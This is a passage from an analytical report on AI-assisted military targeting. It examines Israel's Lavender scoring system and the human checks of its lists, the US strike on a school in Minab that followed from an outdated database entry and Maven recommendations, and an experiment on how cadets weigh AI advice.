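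In the textbook version of this method, the software can only learn how likely a person is to be on the *confirmed* list. That likelihood equals the chance that the person is a militant multiplied by the share of all militants whom intelligence has confirmed. Suppose a man's data gives him a 10% chance of being on the list. The chance that he is a militant is 50% if intelligence has confirmed one militant in five, but 25% if it has confirmed two in five. Nobody can measure that share directly, because it depends on how many militants remain undiscovered. The calculation also assumes that the confirmed militants are typical of the rest. If they are mainly men who were careless with their phones, the software will pick out others who are careless in the same way.

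Another weakness of the method is that developers do not need to give the software examples of confirmed civilians, so it may never learn what an innocent person with many militant contacts looks like. It is unknown whether Lavender's developers corrected for this. Emelie Andersin, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, describes the system more simply as supervised learning from labelled examples, and no outsider has been able to inspect it.

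According to the Post, a person's score could rise for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for frequently changing address and phone number, or for appearing in Hamas files. Andersin also lists names, nicknames and the use of a device that a militant once owned. One of Abraham's sources, quoted by Stop Killer Robots, said that a person with several incriminating features reaches a high rating and "automatically becomes a potential target". An invented 30-year-old who repairs phones in Khan Younis has three such features. A customer who belongs to Hamas has added him to a group chat, and he uses a second-hand handset that once belonged to another member. He has also moved three times and changed his number twice since the war began.

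A change of address is especially poor evidence that someone is a militant. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered people in northern Gaza to go south, and a very large number of civilians moved within days. Behaviour that may have distinguished militants in peacetime became ordinary. Unless the developers removed that feature or retrained the system, displacement would have raised people's scores.

### What commanders decided before a name appeared

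Someone has to choose the score at which a person is added to the target list. If the repairman scores 83, he is listed when the threshold is 80, but at a threshold of 85 his name would never reach an officer's screen. Sylvia (2025) argues that this choice determines how discriminate a whole campaign is, since even a good system can produce an effectively indiscriminate campaign if the threshold is low.

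Some invented figures show why. Suppose a threshold of 90 gives 10,000 names, 400 of them (4%) wrong. Lowering it to 80 adds 27,000 names, of which 3,300 are wrong. The combined list of 37,000 has an error rate of 10%, but the rate among the added names is about 12%. An officer who has heard that the system is 90% accurate will therefore trust it too much for the names closest to the threshold, which most need careful checking.

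Commanders also chose whom to count as a militant. Andersin cites inside sources who said that the army lowered "the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and that the wider definition took in police and civil defence workers. The definition affects the error rate as well as the length of the list. If it includes police officers, an auditor who finds one on the list records a correct identification, so the measured accuracy can stay at 90% while the list contains more people whom a lawyer would call civilians.

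Commanders also decided how much evidence each name needed. Before the war, officers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction. Two people told the Post that the requirement fell to one when the war began. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* retells testimony to The Guardian that describes a similar change. Before 7 October, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off, but afterwards superiors shouted at staff to bring them more targets.

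Commanders reportedly set an allowance for civilian deaths too. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that a source told The Guardian the limit was 15 to 20 for people whom Lavender ranked low. The Post reports about 15 for a low-level Hamas member, citing soldiers' testimonies to the Israeli human rights group Breaking the Silence. A former IDF legal adviser told the Post that in 2014 the accepted figure had been one civilian for a *high-level* militant. Commanders also chose to attack people at home, usually at night, because intelligence staff could find them there more easily. An officer who approved the repairman's name was therefore also accepting that his family would probably die. The law requires a judgement for each strike about whether such an attack is proportionate.

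By the time a proposed target's name reached the officer, the officer could only confirm that the target was a man, look further into his file, or reject him. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but Abraham's sources said that nobody required it. Senior commanders, who could have required it, received reports that did not distinguish an algorithm's finding from a human source's. A former senior official told the Post that "everything was treated as the same."

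### The twenty-second check and the dispute about it

Abraham reports that Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen a person. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to make sure the person was male. The officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. That figure apparently came from the IDF's own test. Ynetnews reports that intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90% of them accurate, after which the army approved the system for extensive use.

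The IDF rejected this account in a written response to The Guardian, saying it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and denied that the database is a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, with no fixed allowance by category. A spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, added that every target needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander, Space War reported. In a later paper on its data tools, the IDF (2024) acknowledged Gospel by name and presented the technology as support for intelligence analysis.

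The denial directly conflicts with the reporting on what Lavender is. Three people told the Post that it scores how likely a person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, which is a prediction about that person. The two accounts of the human check could both be accurate, because the IDF describes its directives while the soldiers describe what they did. A rule that analysts must verify each target does not establish how long they took or what they looked at.

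Some researchers think the first reports misidentified the problem. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". Citing the Post, they interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels that commanders had accepted, meaning Israel's rules of engagement. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made much the same argument to The National (2024). He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, and he warned against assuming that large datasets have "almost supernatural powers".

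The Post's article supports part of this. It reports that vetting a target from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, so not every check took 20 seconds. It also says that people decided to relax the corroboration rule. But it supports Abraham on the more important matter of how little corroboration was sometimes done. One person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another source accepted that staff cut the intelligence work in half because of the war, but added that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

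These two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. If superiors tell an officer that any man above the threshold is an acceptable target, the officer only has to check the target's sex, which takes 20 seconds. The short check would then result from the rules of engagement. It would still matter which explanation was the main one, because training might reduce an officer's excessive trust in the software but would do little about an order to produce more targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, attributes the hurried reviews to a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue.

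One officer told The Guardian he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another trusted the machine more than a grieving colleague, because everyone there had lost people on 7 October and "the machine did it coldly". That officer may have been right to distrust people's judgement in those weeks. But people living through the same events had set the thresholds, defined who counted as a militant and decided how many civilian deaths to allow.

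### What a check for men can detect

A calculation with the reported figures shows how little such a check could accomplish. It needs several assumptions:

- All 37,000 names go through the check, although Abraham's figure is for people marked, and the number attacked is unknown.
- Ten percent of the names, or 3,700, are wrong.
- Women make up 5% of the wrong names. This figure is invented.
- Every correct name belongs to a man.
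- The officer catches every woman and no other error.

The check then removes 185 wrong names, or one in every 200 checked. That leaves 36,815 names, of which 3,515 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 9.5%. At 20 seconds a name, the check takes about 206 hours of work, which a team of 20 could finish in a little over ten hours.

The result depends on the share of women among the wrong names, but the check would be inadequate even if that share were high. If the software had ignored sex and half of the wrong names belonged to women, the officers would remove those 1,850 names, and 5.3% of the remaining list would still be wrong. Every civilian man whom the software had mistaken for a militant, including the repairman, would stay on the list.

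To find him, an officer would have to test the reason why the software might be wrong about him. Different mistakes call for different evidence:

| Why the name is wrong | What an officer would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Two people share a name or nickname | Which of them the intelligence concerns, from an identity number, a face or family details |
| A phone has changed hands | Who uses it now, from a recent call or photograph |
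| The person knows militants but is not one | What the person actually does for the group, from message content or a human source |
| The person has left the group | Whether there is recent evidence of activity |
| The person is a police officer or rescue worker | Whether that job makes somebody a lawful target, which is a question for a lawyer |

The new evidence must also be something the score did not use, as the archived footage of hay would have been for the brigade's truck. The repairman's score of 83 already counted his group chat and second-hand phone, so reading about them again would add nothing. New evidence could come from a neighbour who knows that he repairs phones.

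The reduction from two human sources to one could therefore matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human source wrongly confirms one in five mistaken names and always confirms correct ones. One source would reduce the 3,700 errors to 740, about 2.2% of the remaining list. A second, fully independent source would reduce them to 148, or 0.4%, so dropping it would leave five times as many wrong names. Real sources are less independent, since two informants may repeat the same rumour, so a second one would remove fewer errors.

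Facial recognition can confirm that a person is the one named on a target list, but not that he belongs on it. The Post reports that the IDF obtained live photographs of people inside their homes and used facial recognition to match them with pictures in Lavender's database. The matches seemed correct, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people in the photographs were still active members of Hamas.

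Later strikes did not necessarily correct the list either. Andersin quotes a source who said there was "no supervising mechanism in place to detect the mistake". When American analysts reject one of Maven's detections, they at least give the developers an example to learn from. An officer who approves the phone repairman as a target creates no such example, and the repairman, killed in the strike, cannot report the mistake.

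### Did the army have time to look longer?

Soldiers called the centre that produced the lists the target factory. According to the Post, about 300 people worked there around the clock early in the war. If each worked 12 hours a day, they would have had 151,200 working hours over six weeks, or about four hours for each of 37,000 names. Many had other duties, including vetting the buildings Gospel listed. If only 100 of them checked names, they could still have spent about 80 minutes on each.

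This is a rough estimate, and it spreads the work evenly over six weeks, although commanders wanted targets at once. But even if those 100 people had cleared the whole list in a single week, they would have had nearly 14 minutes for each name, so the number of staff doesn't explain a 20-second check. A shortage of people who could do the work may explain some of it, since the Post reports that the intelligence unit behind these systems had cut Arabic specialists in favour of engineers before the war.

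Supporters of the systems argue that speed saves lives. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel can identify and remove enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. This argument is reasonable when the target is a rocket crew preparing to fire, but the time pressure is artificial when the target is a suspected junior member asleep at home, since under the reported policy that person would probably be there the next night too.

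### Whether the person is at home

After approval, staff still had to know where the person was. In the documentary *NAZA*, directed by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor and premiered in September 2026, officers describe an AI-assisted system that found targets through data from thousands of hacked phones. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, they said that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger an air strike. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that in many cases the target had not been in the house.

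These absences would add to the errors in the list. If 9.5% of the approved names were wrong and the person was away in one strike out of five (a figure invented for illustration), only about 72% of strikes would have hit a house with an actual militant inside. Carefully checking the name would not have prevented the absences, because they arose after the check. Someone would have had to confirm again, just before the bomb fell, that the person was there.

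### How independent is the evidence?

The film is based on interviews with 24 soldiers over three years, but it shares some evidence with the 2024 reports, which weakens it as confirmation of them. Abraham wrote the original Lavender article, and the directors say they published some of the testimonies in +972 and The Guardian soon after hearing them. The Guardian's April 2024 story was not fully independent either, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The Post's investigation is the best independent check on Abraham's reporting, although its anonymous sources could overlap with his.

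AP (2025) reviewed internal company data and found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week of the Hamas attack. The data don't show how much of this commercial AI was used for targeting or whether Lavender ran on any of it.

Outsiders have still not examined the systems. Sylvia writes that without access, nobody can specify how they work. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it had to base much of its analysis on public material and press reports. The IDF has not published the size of its test sample, the thresholds it used, when it changed them, or how many marked people it attacked. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own routine, and without logs, nobody outside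 the army can tell whether he was typical.

Ben Daniel argues that better figures on individual checks would not capture the larger problem. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets within 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. In his view, AI allowed it to bomb on that scale while treating each attack as a separate, legally defensible decision. The officer who looked at the repairman's name had no authority over the length of the list and was not asked to consider the total number of deaths.

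His further claim that Israel could not have killed so many people without AI is harder to establish. In the cabinet account he cites, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told the army to "bring down buildings". A government willing to bomb without approved targets might have killed as many people without Lavender. The systems mattered most if officers would have refused to attack thousands of homes without a file on somebody inside, and the testimony suggests that at least some of them needed one. The officer who said the machine acted coldly added that this "made it easier".

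## The Minab school strike: how an outdated record passed human review

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. The strike killed at least 157 people, most of them children. US targeting records still described the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for about ten years.

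The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Most public information about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN, Semafor and the Associated Press (AP). They agree that the record was out of date, but they differ on who or what should have caught the mistake.

### A school listed as a naval base

The school building was part of the naval compound until a wall was built between them. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images that date the wall to between 2013 and 2016, and puts the school less than 100 yards from the base. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall to 2015. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, which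 reported that the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017. Even if the latest date is right, there were nine years before the strike in which the record could have been updated.

By 2018, commercial satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings at the school. Some pupils were children of officers at the base and others came from the town, according to AP's July 2026 reconstruction, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The school belonged to a network for families with close ties to the IRGC and other state institutions. An analyst reading reports about the school might therefore have found real links to the base, but the pupils were civilians whoever their parents were.

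In 2019, an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged this in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. Bloomberg reported the note in June 2026, in an article that the Los Angeles Times also carried and that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its content by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020.

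The analyst had seen and recorded the school, but somebody still had to copy the finding into the database. It is not publicly known whether the analyst had permission to do that, or asked anyone who did. A US official told AP that the discovery had not spread far enough across intelligence and military staffs, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the entry. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, did not directly address them and pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts.

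A target developer who opened the entry would have found a military classification and nothing to contradict it. Unless the software shows when an entry was last checked, one that nobody has reviewed for years can look the same as one confirmed last month.

The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019, a year after the playground markings were visible from space. If so, a reviewer who studied the attached image before reading the label might have recognised a school. However, the reports may have confused the age of the imagery with the age of the analyst's note, which was also about seven years old.

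The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites, which could have protected the building. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. The office was working on updates until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Without the cuts, the updates might have covered Minab in time, though the original gap predated the cuts by several years.

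### How the building reached the strike list

The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images, usually produce targets for air strikes. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said the two agencies build target databases on the Maven Smart System. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, took the coordinates for Minab from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to AP's March report in Hürriyet Daily News.

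Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the fullest description of what would normally happen next. Albergotti writes that the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance. It probably came from a list that the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If anything seemed odd, they would have asked for computer vision to mark changes between old and new satellite images.

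Under this procedure, people use the change-detection tool only after someone suspects a change. That would have mattered at Minab, where the reviewers' old record gave them little reason to suspect one. Albergotti says it is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison. His sources were former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and much of what they describe is common practice, so their accounts are weaker evidence of what reviewers did in this case.

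Target vetting, an optional further check, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

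Bloomberg's September report describes a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal review said that Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the school site, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

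The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. A building can be on a target list for years and then appear among a program's recommendations because the program drew on that list. The recommendation would then repeat the old classification but look like a new finding. A reviewer who treated Maven's output as independent confirmation of the database would have been relying on the same source twice.

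In July, CNN cited three sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Common Dreams, also summarising CNN, writes that senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway. One of CNN's sources also said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, which is consistent with Bloomberg's account of the 2019 note.

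CNN reports that the software warned people about old data, while Bloomberg reports that it did not flag the old data. Both reports could be true if the alerts came from a different program, which is possible because CNN's sources apparently did not say that the platform was Maven. Both could also be true if the alerts were general. A message that a record is seven years old gives staff a reason to check it, but a specific flag would point out that the record shows a barracks and the newest photograph shows a football pitch. Staff who counted on a specific flag could have treated a general one as routine, particularly if it appeared on hundreds of entries. One of the reports may also be wrong.

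An invented example shows roughly how long obeying the warnings might have taken. Suppose 300 of the first 1,000 targets carried such a warning and each needed four hours of new work. Fifty analysts working 12-hour days could finish the 1,200 hours of work in two days, while ten analysts would need ten days. The attackers could have waited, or struck the other 700 targets first. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

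The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, who look for schools, clinics and homes near a proposed target, might have asked about children even if the database gave no sign of them. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The team at Central Command fell from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official looked at Minab before the strike.

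Suppose, again with invented figures, that such a team had a month of 20 eight-hour days to examine 1,000 planned targets. One person would have less than ten minutes per target, and ten people would have 96. In ten minutes a specialist can search for the site's name and look at a recent image. That might have been enough here, because the school was easy to find. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But one person would also have meetings, sick days and work on current strikes, and would soon have to choose which targets to skip.

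Someone then approved the strike. Neither the person's name nor the contents of the file are public. If the reports are right, the file described a fixed military site and gave precise coordinates, and it may have carried a warning about the age of the intelligence. The approver had the authority to refuse or to order another check of the target. Bryant, who called in thousands of strikes during his military career, told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that targeting only starts with an image and a claim that it shows an enemy site. A targeter then has to corroborate the claim with other intelligence and establish, as close to the attack as possible, which civilians are there.

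### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. AP reports that one father took his ten-year-old son home and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way.

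The first missile hit the school shortly after 11:15, according to a teacher who survived, and a second followed within a minute. Airwars (2026) also quotes a Red Crescent doctor who said that staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second hit them there. Explosions struck at least five buildings across the compound. Someone watching live video during that hour and a half might have seen children and parents in the yard, but no published account mentions anybody watching.

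Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers had used highly accurate guided weapons and that these had not malfunctioned, so the missiles probably went where people had sent them. The mistake came before launch, in deciding what the building was.

Reports differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) counts three on the compound and puts 170 to 264 pupils on the premises. They differ more widely on the number of dead:

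| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, updated October 2026 | at least 157, all named | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils, and a fetus counted separately |
| Just Security | at least 165 | not given separately |
| Iranian state media, first days | 168 | not given separately |
| The Intercept, March 2026 | at least 175 | most |

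The count of 157 is the most reliable, because Airwars went through dozens of sources and identified each person by name. Its upper estimate is 168. The UN mission's figures match Airwars's but may come from the same work, so they may not be independent confirmation. The prosecutor works for a government that used the deaths for propaganda, but he lowered its figure from 168, and Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the 156 people on his list. The New Arab, citing state media, gives 168 children and 14 teachers, which seems to treat an early total as a count of children only.

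Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that in September the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strikes on the school and on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes. Press accounts disagree about the offence. EconoTimes quotes the mission as finding that the United States made "a civilian object the object of an attack", while Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes a finding of "launching an indiscriminate attack". The investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. Without access to American files, the investigators could establish much more about the explosion than about the review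 that preceded it.

### An investigation without a published result

Bloomberg's sources said that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and one of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. But on 7 March, President Donald Trump told reporters that Iran was responsible. Four days later, the press reported a preliminary military finding that American forces had hit the school by mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation that month and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, but delayed a review of the intelligence.

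Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command came closest to an official admission in May, when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American strike. In early July, AP reported that investigators had finished much of their work and that Central Command was reviewing it. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right", while Trump said he had not read it and didn't think the United States was responsible. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

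By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months, but a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment because the matter was still under investigation. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also describes this plan. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its operation in less than a month.

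The delay affects how far readers can rely on the press accounts. Most of the sources are anonymous and close to the same inquiry, so Bloomberg, CNN and AP may share some of them. Several sources also have a stake in how the strike is explained. An official who approved targets would look better if the database or the software were to blame, and a former member of the civilian-harm staff has good reason to stress the cuts. Shanahan, whom both Semafor and Bloomberg quote, helped create Maven.

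### Testing the explanations

If bad data explains the strike, it could have happened without AI, and other entries in the same database should also be wrong. There is evidence for both points. The unconnected note, the hand-entered database and its late replacement all predate the war, and The Decoder reports that targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Correcting a single entry in 2019 would probably have saved the school. But bad data explains why the building was on the list better than why it stayed there. An internet search could have exposed the error, and according to CNN, officials knew that much of the data was old.

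Human neglect would mean that somebody had the necessary information or a clear warning, had the power to act, and did not. The bypassed alerts that CNN reported fit this definition closely, as do the repeated reviews that changed nothing. But the charge does not fit everyone involved. The analyst who found the school in 2019 recorded it, and nobody showed the target to the civilian-harm staff who had lost their jobs. If CNN is right, the charge applies most to the senior officials who had the warnings and went ahead.

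Albergotti makes a stronger claim, that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. That is plausible for software that compares new satellite images with old ones or searches public records, since either method could have revealed the school. It is much less plausible for software that ranks sites from an existing database, because it would repeat the database's mistake. Bloomberg's sources describe Maven, the system Central Command was using, as doing something like this ranking. A different kind of AI might have prevented the strike, but that doesn't show that Maven didn't contribute to it.

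If over-reliance on AI explains the error, staff checked less because they had Maven, and the same people with the same time would have checked more carefully without it. The best evidence for this comes from Bloomberg's sources, who said colleagues trusted the recommendations and expected the software to catch outdated data. This would be a less obvious form of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

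Palantir rejects the explanation. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true even if users misunderstood what the software did. If Maven was not meant to check the intelligence, but some of its users believed that it did, nobody may have been checking it. Users can easily make this mistake when a platform gathers every source onto one screen, because they may assume the sources have already been compared.

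CNN's account counts against a simple version of the over-reliance theory, because in it officials ignored a computer's warnings. People who generally trusted software too much should have heeded them. If both reports are right, officials accepted the output that let them proceed and ignored the output that would have slowed them down, which points to a wish for speed more than to trust in software. One could test this by comparing how often reviewers sent back targets that Maven had recommended with how often they sent back targets of similar age from other sources, but only the Pentagon has those figures.

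If time pressure caused the error, mistakes would cluster among targets that staff finalised in a hurry, and another few days would have exposed this one. Erfan reports that an order for an extensive assault came in the final days of February and left staff far less time than in past conflicts. With Maven, they built and vetted target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have extremely little time to review intelligence, and that "mistakes will be made". Haste can also cause mistakes without AI. O'Connor cites the American warship *Vincennes*, whose overwhelmed crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

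Time pressure does not fully explain the error, because the record was wrong for years when nobody was in a hurry. Reviewers had several chances to check the building and missed the error each time. Extra days would have helped only if reviewers had used them to consult sources other than the existing record, as the alerts reportedly prompted them to do.

The reports support a combination of three causes, some better established than others. The outdated record is the most certain, since every account includes it and satellite images confirm that the site had changed. The evidence for the second cause, the decision to strike without re-verifying old intelligence, comes from CNN's three sources, but it fits what sources told Bloomberg about time pressure. That decision was also the last point at which somebody could easily have prevented the deaths. Misplaced trust in Maven is the least certain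 cause, because the evidence for it depends on officials' descriptions of what their colleagues believed.

Maven could have contributed to the strike even if nobody trusted it too much, because it turned hours of work into minutes. Without it, staff could not have prepared so many targets so fast, and commanders would have had to strike fewer sites or start later. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

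### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military also uses more public information in the process and has tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

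These changes address much of what reportedly went wrong. If Maven had compared the entry for Minab with a business listing and a recent photograph, it might have shown a reviewer the contradiction even if nobody had noticed anything odd. Palantir described the new functions as a way to find problems "that human review missed", which is close to the task it had said was not its responsibility.

However, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a clinic that the database lists as a barracks, an analyst can remove the clinic from that day's targets, but the database will still list it as a barracks. Unless somebody also changes the entry by hand, a planner who uses the database a year later may find the same error and have to rely on Maven or another person to catch it again. Roughly the same thing happened to the analyst's discovery in 2019, which was correct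 but stayed in the wrong system. Connecting the databases and finishing MARS would do more to fix this problem than a better alert would, but the work is slower and more tedious.

A flag's effect also depends on how people respond to it. According to CNN, officials already had warnings and bypassed them. If a flag only turns an entry yellow, a commander in a hurry can do the same. The flag would be harder to ignore if the software removed the target from the strike list until a named person had resolved the contradiction, but the published descriptions of the changes don't say that it does. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide. This protects commanders' authority but also leaves them free to override a correct warning.

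Too many false alarms could also make reviewers less careful. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 planned targets are really civilian buildings, and that a hypothetical checker catches four of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other 995. Reviewers then receive about 104 flags, of which 100 are false alarms. After dismissing 30 or 40 in a row, they may well stop looking closely and could miss the four correct ones. The fifth civilian building has no flag, and staff who are used to relying on flags may assume it is safe to strike. A more sensitive checker might catch it, but would probably raise more false alarms. Central Command would need enough people to investigate each flag properly, and the reported changes do not include rebuilding the civilian-harm teams.

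No one has published a test of how many errors the new functions catch. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them, which makes these additions a real improvement. He worried more about whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Correcting a record after a child is named among the dead is a poor substitute for correcting it after an analyst's note, but someone still has to enter the correction in the database.

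## Experiments and accidents: following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Outsiders can't easily judge whether officers at Central Command trusted Maven too much, because nobody knows how the same officers would have treated the same targets without it. Researchers can make this kind of comparison in experiments by giving people a task, varying the advice at random, and counting how often the advice turns a right answer into a wrong one or fails to correct a wrong one. Few such experiments have involved soldiers, and none put participants under fire. Official inquiries into two sets of accidents with older air-defence systems provide some of the missing evidence.

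### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were all taking a compulsory international relations course and earned a little course credit for taking part. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey in nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

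Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They compared the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each and part of the picture obscured. On the first five of these ten, a careful participant could work out the right answer. On some of the harder ones, one of the three features was completely hidden.

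After participants gave a first answer, they received a message with a teammate's opinion. The message described the teammate as either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch. The researchers randomly assigned the teammate's type and testing status, and whether the advice was correct. In a ninth condition, which served as the control, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

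Because of the random assignment, the advice was wrong about half the time. With two possible answers, this was no better than chance, but participants had no way of knowing that.

### Two ways of counting the same mistakes

The main results cover only the easier trials with AI advice. The fourth row of the table is a calculation that assumes exactly half of the advice was wrong.

| | Cadets | Public |
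|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | about 7.8% | about 18.0% |
| Adjusted estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

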